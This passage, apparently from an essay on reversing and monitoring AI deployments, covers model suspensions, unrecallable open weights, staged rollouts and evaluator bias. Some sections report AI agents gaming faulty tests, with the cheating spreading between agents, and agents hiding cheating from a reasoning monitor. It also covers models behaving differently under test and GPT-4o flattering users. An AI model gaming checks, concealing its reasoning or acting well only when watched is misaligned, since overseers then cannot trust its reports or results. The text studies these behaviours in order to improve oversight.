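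Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also said they involved prompts for defensive work. On this evidence, the specific finding was probably a false alarm, although the government may have had other reasons it did not publish.

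Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department removed the controls on both models on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own platforms the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also promised to give designated government agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff to help with testing, and warn them promptly about serious jailbreaks. This gave the government a chance to look for problems before a release, when fewer people would lose anything if it objected. According to *Fable's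 Return and Fallout*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July.

Anthropic and several partners also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use this scale to match its response to the danger, as the European Commission's idea of proportionality requires. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low for what it added to existing tools.

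### What the interruption cost

Security teams lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Scientific American quotes the cybersecurity scholar Peter Swire, who argued that cutting off foreign users could also harm American security by leaving allies' critical infrastructure less protected. Mythos 5 was unavailable to approved American organisations for two weeks and to Anthropic's foreign partners for longer.

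Subscribers lost part of what they had paid for. Anthropic had promised to include Fable 5 in paid plans until 22 June, but the shutdown came after three days. When the model returned, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* reports. Anthropic offered partial refunds to customers who had upgraded since the launch and then cancelled, according to Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable*. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and some users complained that the model refused basic questions about biology.

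The disruption could have been much worse. Twimbit's *Fable 5 three days down one lasting lesson* points out that most companies had not yet built anything serious on the model. Anthropic's other models also stayed online, so many customers had a fallback.

The suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours. It is much weaker evidence about withdrawing one that people have used for a year. It also supports critics' claim that precautionary measures are not fully reversible. The restriction lasted only 18 days, but the model came back with tighter limits, and customers had learned that a government could take it away without notice.

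### GPT-4o and its users

GPT-4o shows that a deployment is harder to undo once people rely on the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April and finished in about a day, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This repaired the software quickly and successfully, but it could not undo what people had done on the model's advice over the previous three days, and OpenAI had no way to find out most of it.

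On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others had become attached to its personality. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days, and Sam Altman called the sudden removal a mistake. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said in *Retiring GPT-4o* (2026) that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

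The 0.1% figure understates the dependence, since most users could not choose GPT-4o without paying. Even so, 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is several hundred thousand people. Giving users six more months with the old model probably made the final withdrawal easier, but a developer that had to remove a dangerous model could not offer that time. Some of the people it was harming might also be among those who fought hardest to keep it.

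In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) distinguishes cheap, reversible *patches* from costlier *pivots* that are harder to reverse. The flattering update was a patch, while replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was closer to a pivot. In Buhai's economic model, a company's debts don't affect when it releases an easily reversible patch, but they can distort the timing of a pivot. The distortion can be larger if the pivot is harder to reverse. If this is right, a regulator with limited staff should examine pivots first, because financial pressure can distort them more and mistakes in them are harder to undo.

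### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this power, because anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the publisher. They can also pass the weights on, or train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Releasing a later version with better safeguards doesn't solve this, because people can keep the old one.

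A developer cannot take back a model's weights once other people have copied them. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove the ones on people's own computers. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect, so keeping its deployment reversible includes protecting them.

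Recall efforts can have some effect. Hosting sites can remove a model's files, and cloud companies can refuse to run it. The largest models need expensive hardware, so these steps would stop many casual users from running them. They would do little to stop a criminal group or a government with its own computers.

Even a developer that never publishes its weights can keep a capability to itself only until a competitor that publishes its weights catches up. If the best open-weight models were about six months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, the organisations that received Mythos Preview in April would have had until about October to repair their software before anyone could download a comparable model.

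A particular dangerous skill might spread faster or slower than this, and the gap could grow if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. But with a gap this short, withholding a capability mainly gives people time to make repairs. If the company withholds its cyber model for three months and hospitals fix nothing, the hospitals will be about as vulnerable afterward as before.

The gap also limits what a recall can achieve. Kimi K2.7, whose Chinese developer publishes its weights, was among the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit. Suspending Fable 5 could not remove that ability from anyone who already had Kimi.

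Before publishing a model's weights, a developer could offer the model over the internet for several months, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are good. However, the online version would have safeguards that people with the weights can remove, so the developer should also have testers remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them.

### Building in a way back

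Other deployments are easier to reverse if someone prepares for it before launch. The bank could keep its old payment software in working order and retain some staff who know how to use it. They would need regular practice, because skills fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths that might become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but the result is a good reason not to assume that people can simply take over again.

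The bank can also restrict what the agent may do. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose denying AI systems authority over decisions that would be very hard to reverse, and direct control of critical resources such as weapons or large accounts. They would also stop AI systems from expanding their own permissions without outside approval. These limits are sensible, but someone still has to decide which decisions are too hard to reverse.

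Shu and Wei also point out that many low-risk actions can add up to a high risk, as repeated small chances of ruin do. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of irreversible harm, has about a 97% chance of causing such harm within a year. A bank that assessed each action separately would miss this cumulative risk.

Delay can turn an irreversible action into a reversible one. Suppose a fault makes a bank's AI agent send £20,000 a day to the wrong people, and staff notice after two days. The bank loses £40,000 if payments leave immediately, £20,000 if it holds each one for a day, and nothing if it holds them for two. To prevent the whole loss, the hold must last as long as staff take to notice the fault, but it also delays every correct payment. The bank might therefore hold only payments to new recipients. Where delay is impossible, it can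 limit the agent to tasks where money can repair any mistake, and set aside a fund for those repairs.

The bank's contract could also require the supplier to keep the previous version available for six months, return the bank's data in a usable format, and give notice before withdrawing a model. These terms would not have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown, because a government order overrides a contract. Gartner advised companies affected by the shutdown to rank their processes by factors including reversibility and dependence on the model, and to find fallback skills and tools.

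An *expiry date* ends permission to use a system unless someone renews it. Supporters of the bank's agent then have to make the case for continuing to use it, instead of critics having to persuade the bank to stop. Renewal can easily become a formality if the bank no longer has an alternative, so the bank should have to show before each renewal that the old process still works.

### A score for reversible actions

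Engineers have begun to build reversibility into the decisions of individual AI agents. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, a system that checks repairs proposed by a language model when part of an online service fails. It tries each proposed repair on a simplified copy of the service and estimates its *blast radius*, B, which measures how much of the service the repair would disrupt. It then calculates a score:

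score = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same failure, and r measures, from 0 to 1, how easily people can undo that type of repair. GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if the score is at least 0.6, and otherwise asks a person.

Suppose two repairs each have half the maximum blast radius. Restoring earlier settings has an r of 0.9 and scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.95, so GuardedAct does it immediately. Restarting a service has an r of 0.1 and scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.55, so a person has to approve it.

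| Type of repair | r | Score at half the maximum blast radius | Score at the maximum | Automatic if B / Bmax is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore earlier settings | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 73% |
| Redirect traffic | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 57% |
| Drain a service | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 44% |

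Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials with five kinds of fault on a test version of a social network. When the language model acted without checks, the service recovered in 64% of trials, and the repairs damaged 25.6% of the parts that had been healthy. With GuardedAct's checks, the service recovered in 87.4% of trials, and the repairs damaged 5.2% of the healthy parts. The checks added about eight seconds of simulation per repair and required a person's attention for 35% of repairs.

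The score can let very disruptive repairs go ahead without human approval, which would matter more outside a test network. Restoring earlier settings always scores at least 0.9, so GuardedAct never requires approval for it, however much of the service it would disrupt. The score also doesn't measure the absolute size of the damage, because B is relative to the other options. If every proposed repair would disrupt a whole hospital network, one that disrupts a little less than the others could still go ahead automatically. Anyone adapting the formula for such a setting should add a fixed limit on B.

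Without any checks, 45% of attempted rollbacks failed. With GuardedAct, 10% still failed, which shows why a rollback plan needs testing.

### Testing a promise of reversibility

A supplier can easily claim that its system is reversible. A regulator could instead certify reversibility by operational tests, in which the organisation that uses the system has to reverse it while inspectors watch. For the city that screens benefit claims, the certificate might depend on tests like these:

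| What the city must undo | Test | Hypothetical pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Restore the earlier version and compare its results on 200 saved claims | Identical results within four hours |
| Actions | Find and correct 500 wrong decisions that inspectors have planted in test records | 99% corrected within ten days |
| Dependence | Process every new claim without the system for two weeks | No payment more than three days late |

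Inspectors should choose the date of the last test and keep it secret, because the city could otherwise hire temporary staff for it. They should repeat the test every year, since experienced caseworkers retire and suppliers change their models. The test would be expensive and might delay some payments, so it is hard to justify for a system that sorts office mail.

No drill can show that a capability will not spread, so whoever certifies a model with published weights should state plainly that nobody can recall it. A system that passes all three tests can still cause irreversible harm, such as by delaying a payment until a family has lost its home. The tests measure how well the city can recover, so the city must also limit the harm it could not repair afterward.

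### Many reversible steps

A society could test every AI system in this way and still lose the ability to do without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future through small steps, without any AI system suddenly seizing power.

They first claim that economies and states serve people partly because they need people. An employer has to pay its workers enough to keep them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and people can refuse. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each employer and government agency has a reason to switch, and those that don't will fall behind competitors that do. People then lose the influence that came from being needed.

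Losses in one area also weaken the remedies in another. Voters might normally ask the state to restrain companies that no longer need workers, but a state that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen. People who rely on AI for news and advice may also be less likely to object. By the time many people want to reverse these changes, they may no longer have the power to do so.

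Steps that are each reversible on their own can become irreversible together. Suppose a country has ten benefit offices. An office needs 60 trained caseworkers to work without AI, and each office that still works this way could lend 20 caseworkers to another office. When an office adopts AI, it dismisses its caseworkers.

| Offices using AI | Staff the other offices can lend | Staff needed to restore one office | Staff needed to restore all of them |
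|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 140 | 60 | 180 |
| 7 | 60 | 60 | 420 |
| 8 | 40 | 60 | 480 |

After the third office, officials can no longer restore all the offices at once. If they check each time only whether they could reverse the latest step, they won't find a problem until the seventh. If the offices use the same model and its supplier suddenly has to withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, some claimants will go unpaid.

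### Replies, and a limit on total dependence

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this kind of disempowerment is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. He argues that people could then ask their AI systems to warn them of the danger and protect their interests. But a system that follows its designers' intentions may serve the company that built it rather than the person using it. Someone with no income or political influence may also be unable to afford a capable AI to represent them.

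Another reply is that people already depend on technologies they can't give up, and still control them. A modern city could not last long without electricity, yet governments regulate power companies and voters argue about where the power should come from. People might likewise keep control of AI they depend on. But electricity doesn't replace the officials who regulate it or the journalists who investigate them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for AI that takes over judgement and enforcement, and much weaker for AI that designs turbines.

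Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI spreads slowly is also somewhat reassuring, because people would have time to notice a loss of influence. But slow change can be harder to notice than a sudden crisis, and noticing it helps only if people can still act.

A limit on total dependence would answer at least part of the argument. Officials would add up the work people would have to take over if every system with a common point of failure stopped at once. That total should not exceed what people could take over before serious harm began. In the example, the limit is two offices. If the country divided its offices between two suppliers that were very unlikely to fail together, it could allow four. A failure would then close only two offices, and the remaining six could lend 120 people to cover them.

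The limit should apply to essential services such as benefits, hospitals, payments and power. It would need a regulator that can check which models all of these services use, because no single hospital or bank knows how many others rely on the same one. Different brands may also share a weakness if they use the same underlying model or cloud company, or if one government could order them all to shut down.

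Spare staff would preserve people's ability to take the work back from AI, but not necessarily their power to insist on it. To protect that power, a country might also reserve certain decisions for humans, such as those about elections, criminal punishment and the use of force, and employ enough people in these areas that leaders still need their cooperation. Nobody knows how many would be enough. The country would also have to pay people for work that AI could do more cheaply, and competition with other countries would give it a reason to keep reducing the number it employs.

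## Whether monitoring finds harm in time

The bank's pilot was better than a full release only if staff caught more than 60% of flaws. Similarly, being able to reverse a deployment helps only if somebody notices that it should be reversed. *Monitoring* means collecting evidence of harm while a system is in use, with rules for acting on that evidence. It can expose some faults within days, but others take years to appear or look like ordinary bad luck.

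### A rollout for the ambulance service

Suppose an ambulance service with twelve control rooms has bought software that ranks emergency calls. It first measures how well dispatchers do without the software, which gives it a *baseline*. They wrongly treat 12 in every 1,000 cardiac arrests as non-urgent. Without this figure, the service could not tell later whether the software was an improvement.

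The next step is shadow deployment. For three months, analysts compare the software's hidden rankings of live calls with what the ambulance crews found. This exposes the software to bad phone lines and panicking callers without risk to patients.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sequence on upgrades to the skills of simulated robots. Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the regressions (things an upgrade had made worse) that isolated tests alone missed. Installing every upgrade directly gave slightly higher task success than the staged process, 72.9% against 67.4%, but by the final round 60% of the direct installations were unsafe, compared with none under the staged process.

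In the third step, one control room uses the rankings for six months while the others carry on as before. Live use can reveal problems that earlier tests missed, and Amsterdam abandoned a welfare-fraud model after a pilot revealed such problems. Before the first live call, the service writes down a *stopping rule*, the result that would end the trial. The service expects 200 cardiac arrests during the trial. Software as good as the dispatchers would misrank 2.4 of them on average, and the service could set the rule to stop at the fourth error or the sixth.

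| Trial stops at | Chance of stopping if the software is as good as dispatchers | If it makes twice as many errors | If it makes three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth error | 22% | 71% | 93% |
| Sixth error | 4% | 35% | 72% |

The stricter rule would end more than a fifth of trials of adequate software. The looser one would miss a doubling of deadly errors about two-thirds of the time. A larger trial would reduce both problems but expose more patients to the software. A false alarm here mainly causes delay, which is less serious than the deaths from a missed harm, so the service should probably stop the trial at the fourth error.

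It has to choose in advance because people who have spent a year on a project can find an excuse for each error. Frequent checking also raises the risk of false alarms. If analysts ran a separate statistical test on each week's calls, with a 5% false alarm rate, adequate software would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 weeks (1 − 0.95²⁰). Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore recommends fixed limits or statistical methods designed for repeated checks. Lonkar also wants the system to stay unchanged during the trial, so that the version in use is still the one that passed the earlier tests.

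If the trial succeeds, the service extends the software to three control rooms and then to all twelve, checking the results each time. It continues monitoring afterwards, as the EU AI Act will require, because callers, staff habits and software versions change. The service also needs a working rollback. In the robot simulations, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases where performance drifted after activation.

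The service's own analysts count the errors. The duty manager can switch the software off immediately, and only the medical director can allow a restart. The supplier sees the figures but can't change the rule. Access and expertise don't guarantee complete coverage, though. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported gaps in one company's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

### What a clean pilot proves

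If a pilot causes no harm in n independent uses, people can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm per use is below about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. It holds because a system with a probability p of harm per use has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n uses without any. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n.

A pilot of 300,000 uses with no harmful events is still consistent with a harm rate as high as 1 in 100,000. At ten billion uses a day, that rate would mean 100,000 harmful events daily. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the pilot can't establish that.

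The rule also assumes that monitoring catches every case. If it catches only a fifth, the limit is five times higher.

| Uses with no harm noticed | Highest plausible rate if monitoring catches every case | Events a day at ten billion uses | Highest plausible rate if it catches a fifth | Events a day at ten billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 in 200 | 50 million |
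| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 500,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 2 million | 5,000 |

A similar calculation can show whether a pilot is big enough. A pilot of 300,000 uses has a 95% chance of revealing a fault that causes harm in 1 in 100,000 uses, if staff notice every case. If they notice only a fifth of cases, the chance falls to 45%, below the 60% that the bank needed.

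Staff can estimate their catch rate by searching in two different ways. Suppose customer complaints reveal 40 wrong payments and an audit of the same accounts finds 50, with ten on both lists. Complaints revealed a fifth of the cases the audit found, so the 40 they revealed are probably about a fifth of the total, which would be about 200. The true total may be higher, because some wrong payments are hard to find by either method.

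The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the pilot's uses are independent and resemble later ones. A flaw may cause no losses in a million payments, then thousands of losses in a day once criminals discover it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial of AI in breast screening came close to an ideal rollout. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four Swedish screening sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. This saved a great deal of work, but a single reader might miss cancers.

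Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe a safety analysis planned for when 80,000 women had joined the trial. They could halt the trial if screening with AI found only three cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual five. Screening with AI found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group.

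Throughout the trial, the clinic also watched the recall rate, the share of women it called back for further examination. A fall below the earlier average of 2.1% could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The recall rate was a rough measure, but it was available much sooner than a count of confirmed cancers.

The formal limit was lenient, since the AI group could have passed while finding only four cancers per 1,000 women, over a fifth fewer than the control group. The analysis also came late, after about 40,000 women had been screened with AI support. By the usual sample-size formula, a total of roughly 33,000 women would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall from five to three cancers found per 1,000, so an earlier check seems to have been possible.

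Neither check could count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. To count those, the researchers had to follow the women for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

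The trial's standard, also set in advance, was that AI should lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. AI met this standard narrowly, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result came in January 2026, over three years after the last woman had joined. A bad result would have come too late for the women in the trial but in time for most of those screened later.

Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. Overdiagnosis deserves attention because the safety analysis found 60 in situ cancers (cancers that have not spread into surrounding tissue) with AI and 38 without, and some in situ cancers never become dangerous.

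The benefit also appeared in a larger population. The German *PRAIM Studie* covered 463,094 women at 12 sites and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Still, the study makes it less likely that the Swedish result depended on one clinic.

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. But the software is updated faster than a two-year follow-up can be completed. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. That looks like an improvement, but it also changes which mammograms get a second reader. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's images so that researchers could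 run new versions on cases with known outcomes. Such tests can catch a bad update quickly, but they can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

### Waymo on streets and freeways

California makes companies introduce self-driving cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. Waymo received a permit for driverless testing in 2018. Since August 2023 it has been able to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

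Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark for the same areas was 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Waymo is not a neutral judge of its own cars, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, it releases the underlying data, and it has published the method in peer-reviewed journals.

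Waymo assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raised the human figure to account for them. This is reasonable, since its own cars record even minor contact. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be smaller but still large, at about 74%.

The evidence on serious injuries varies by city. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of its areas and lists a 100% reduction for each area. The rule of three gives a more cautious interpretation.

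| Area | Driverless miles | Serious-injury crashes | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

By this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles but could still be worse in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance the cars drove in Atlanta, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo's combined figure for all five areas, 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, is much better evidence than the Atlanta result alone.

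All these benchmarks exclude freeways, where the November incidents happened. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted both of Waymo's driverless permits and called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

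Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The cars went back one stage, from commercial rides to tests with trained specialists, which EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) says would continue. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems.

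This is an encouraging example of monitoring. The regulator acted six days after the construction incident, used near misses as evidence and restricted only the kind of driving that had gone wrong. But Potter notes that safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026. Whatever Waymo corrected the first time was not enough, so the decision to resume the rides needs as demanding a test as the decision to start them.

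It also illustrates a limit of staged release. The cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles on city streets, but this had not established that they could handle a closed freeway lane. Each new setting needs its own baseline and small initial deployment.

### When the evaluator is too generous

Radiologists and police officers supplied much of the evidence about these two systems, but developers increasingly use automated evaluators to judge AI systems. A biased evaluator can cause an otherwise careful process to fail. Lonkar simulated this problem for AI agents that propose changes to themselves.

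In each simulated campaign, an agent proposed ten changes. Each change had an even chance of raising the agent's true score by 0.25 or lowering it by 0.10. In the worst case, the evaluator overestimated every change by 0.25, so a harmful change appeared to raise the score by 0.15. A change passed if its estimated improvement was at least 0.05.

The naive rule allowed for random error in the evaluator's scores but not for bias. It accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. The other three may well have had no harmful changes to accept, since about three campaigns should have ten good changes in a row by chance.

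The stricter rule checked the evaluator for bias. For each proposed change, the evaluator and a more trustworthy reference, such as a panel of human judges, both scored a second, separate sample. The average difference between their scores estimated the evaluator's bias, and the rule subtracted a cautious version of that estimate before deciding. This correction exposed the harmful changes, and none passed in 3,000 campaigns.

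| Observations per sample | Evaluator's bias | Campaigns with a harmful change, naive rule | Campaigns with a harmful change, stricter rule | Good changes accepted, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.25 | 2,997 | 0 | 100% |

The naive rule accepted every good change. With 5,000 observations per sample and the worst bias, the stricter rule rejected about a third of them. When the evaluator was unbiased, the stricter rule rejected nearly half of them and prevented no harm. With larger samples, the stricter rule no longer rejected good changes, but the naive rule did not improve, because more data reduces random error but not bias.

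Good reference scores can take a lot of work to produce. A panel that spent one minute on each of 20,000 answers would need more than 300 hours for one measure of one proposed change. A developer might therefore reserve the stricter rule for changes that could do serious damage.

The protection also depends on a representative second sample. In another test, the evaluator's bias was 0.05 in that sample and 0.25 in the data that decided the outcome. The stricter rule then accepted harmful changes in all 3,000 campaigns. These are simulations with invented effects, so the percentages don't predict how often real agents would fail. Based on these results, though, a regulator could ask whether anyone has recently compared the automated evaluator with a better measure.

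### Cheating that spreads

A pilot might also mislead because AI agents behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any problem they could not solve. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

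When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and of those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. A company that tested its agents one at a time would have missed almost all of the cheating that occurred in teams.

Vaid planted one cheater in each network of 256 agents and let each agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

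Large numbers alone did not cause this. When agents in teams of 256 had an empty record, only two of 159 cheated. The relevant difference between a small test and a large deployment may therefore be whether the agents can see each other's work, which a developer can reproduce in a fairly small pilot. The rule of three also doesn't apply to agents that can see each other's work, because their actions are not independent.

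In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

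The results differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although a cheating rate of up to about 3.5% is still consistent with that result. The cheating also did not spread to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating would start on its own in a real company. The results are still a strong reason to test agents together if they will work together.

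### Harms that raise no alarm

A crash is easy to record because it has a time, a place and a police report, but many other harms only slightly raise the rate of something already common. Suppose a companion chatbot raises the share of its users who become depressed in a year from 5% to 5.2%. With a million users, that is 2,000 extra cases, but no doctor could tell which patients they were, so incident reports would not reveal the increase. Researchers would need to follow about 190,000 users and as many similar non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

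Staged release can help monitoring find harm if the developer plans it as an experiment. The developer could launch a chatbot in a random half of 40 regions and in the rest a year later, and let researchers compare health records between the two groups. If the most enthusiastic regions go first, any difference in health may only reflect who lives there.

Averages can hide harm to a few people. A screening system may become slightly more accurate overall but much worse for people with one rare condition. Lonkar points out that checking more subgroups requires more data, and that an average score can hide a rare catastrophe. A monitor should therefore count the most serious events separately.

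A system can also fail unnoticed where people assume it works. Hospitals were already using the sepsis tool that missed two thirds of cases, and routine use had not revealed the problem before outside researchers checked the tool. Sánchez reports that it scored 0.63 at telling patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hospitals that look only at the results of doctors working with AI could likewise miss a decline in what doctors can do without it, like the one in the Polish colonoscopy clinics.

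Because people often don't know when AI is affecting them, a low number of complaints is weak evidence that CV-screening software is fair. An employer could have people review a random sample of rejected applications, including those nobody complained about.

These checks cost money and mostly benefit people outside the company, so a developer has little reason to pay for them unless a regulator requires them. When harms take years to appear, monitoring will often find them too late to help the first users, but a longer early stage with fewer users at least limits how many people are exposed.

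### Systems that behave differently under test

Monitoring can also fail because a system behaves differently when it is monitored. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and reduce their pollution until it was over. Repeating the same kind of test would not have exposed the problem.

An AI model can learn to do this in training, without anyone programming it to. Vaid describes 2025 research in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading AI agents' written reasoning. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong pressure to score well kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A developer should therefore keep some of its monitors out of training, even though training against them would make the model look better.

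How easily a model can recognise a test depends on the step of the rollout. In shadow deployment, it might detect that its outputs have no effect. A live group is harder to recognise as a test if its members, tools and data look like those in ordinary use. Surprise checks on real work are better still, because a model that can't detect when people are watching has less opportunity to behave well only then.

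If investigators find that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, they should discount its earlier clean results. The n in the rule of three should then include only uses that the model could not have recognised as tests, and for a new model that number may be close to zero.

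## Whether public participation changes decisions

Public participation is supposed to let people object to an AI system before it is running, while monitoring finds harm only afterwards. Participation has worked if it changed whether, where or how an organisation deployed the system, and if an outsider can trace that change to what people said.

Turnout and satisfaction don't show whether public participation changed a decision. If 300 people attend a city's workshops on a benefits system and 90% of them feel heard, but the city then launches exactly the system it had planned, the workshops changed nothing. A single bad-tempered meeting with twelve claimants has more influence if it leads another city to stop using data about claimants' relatives.

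Showing that public participation changed a plan requires a record of the plan before and after, which a participation ledger can supply. It also requires some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. This is much harder to establish, because the city's lawyers may have been about to give the same advice as the public.

### Three government consultations

In *Lost in Translation*, Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined one AI consultation in each of three countries. They asked how and when the government approached the public, what material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who took part, and whether the government showed that it had used the replies.

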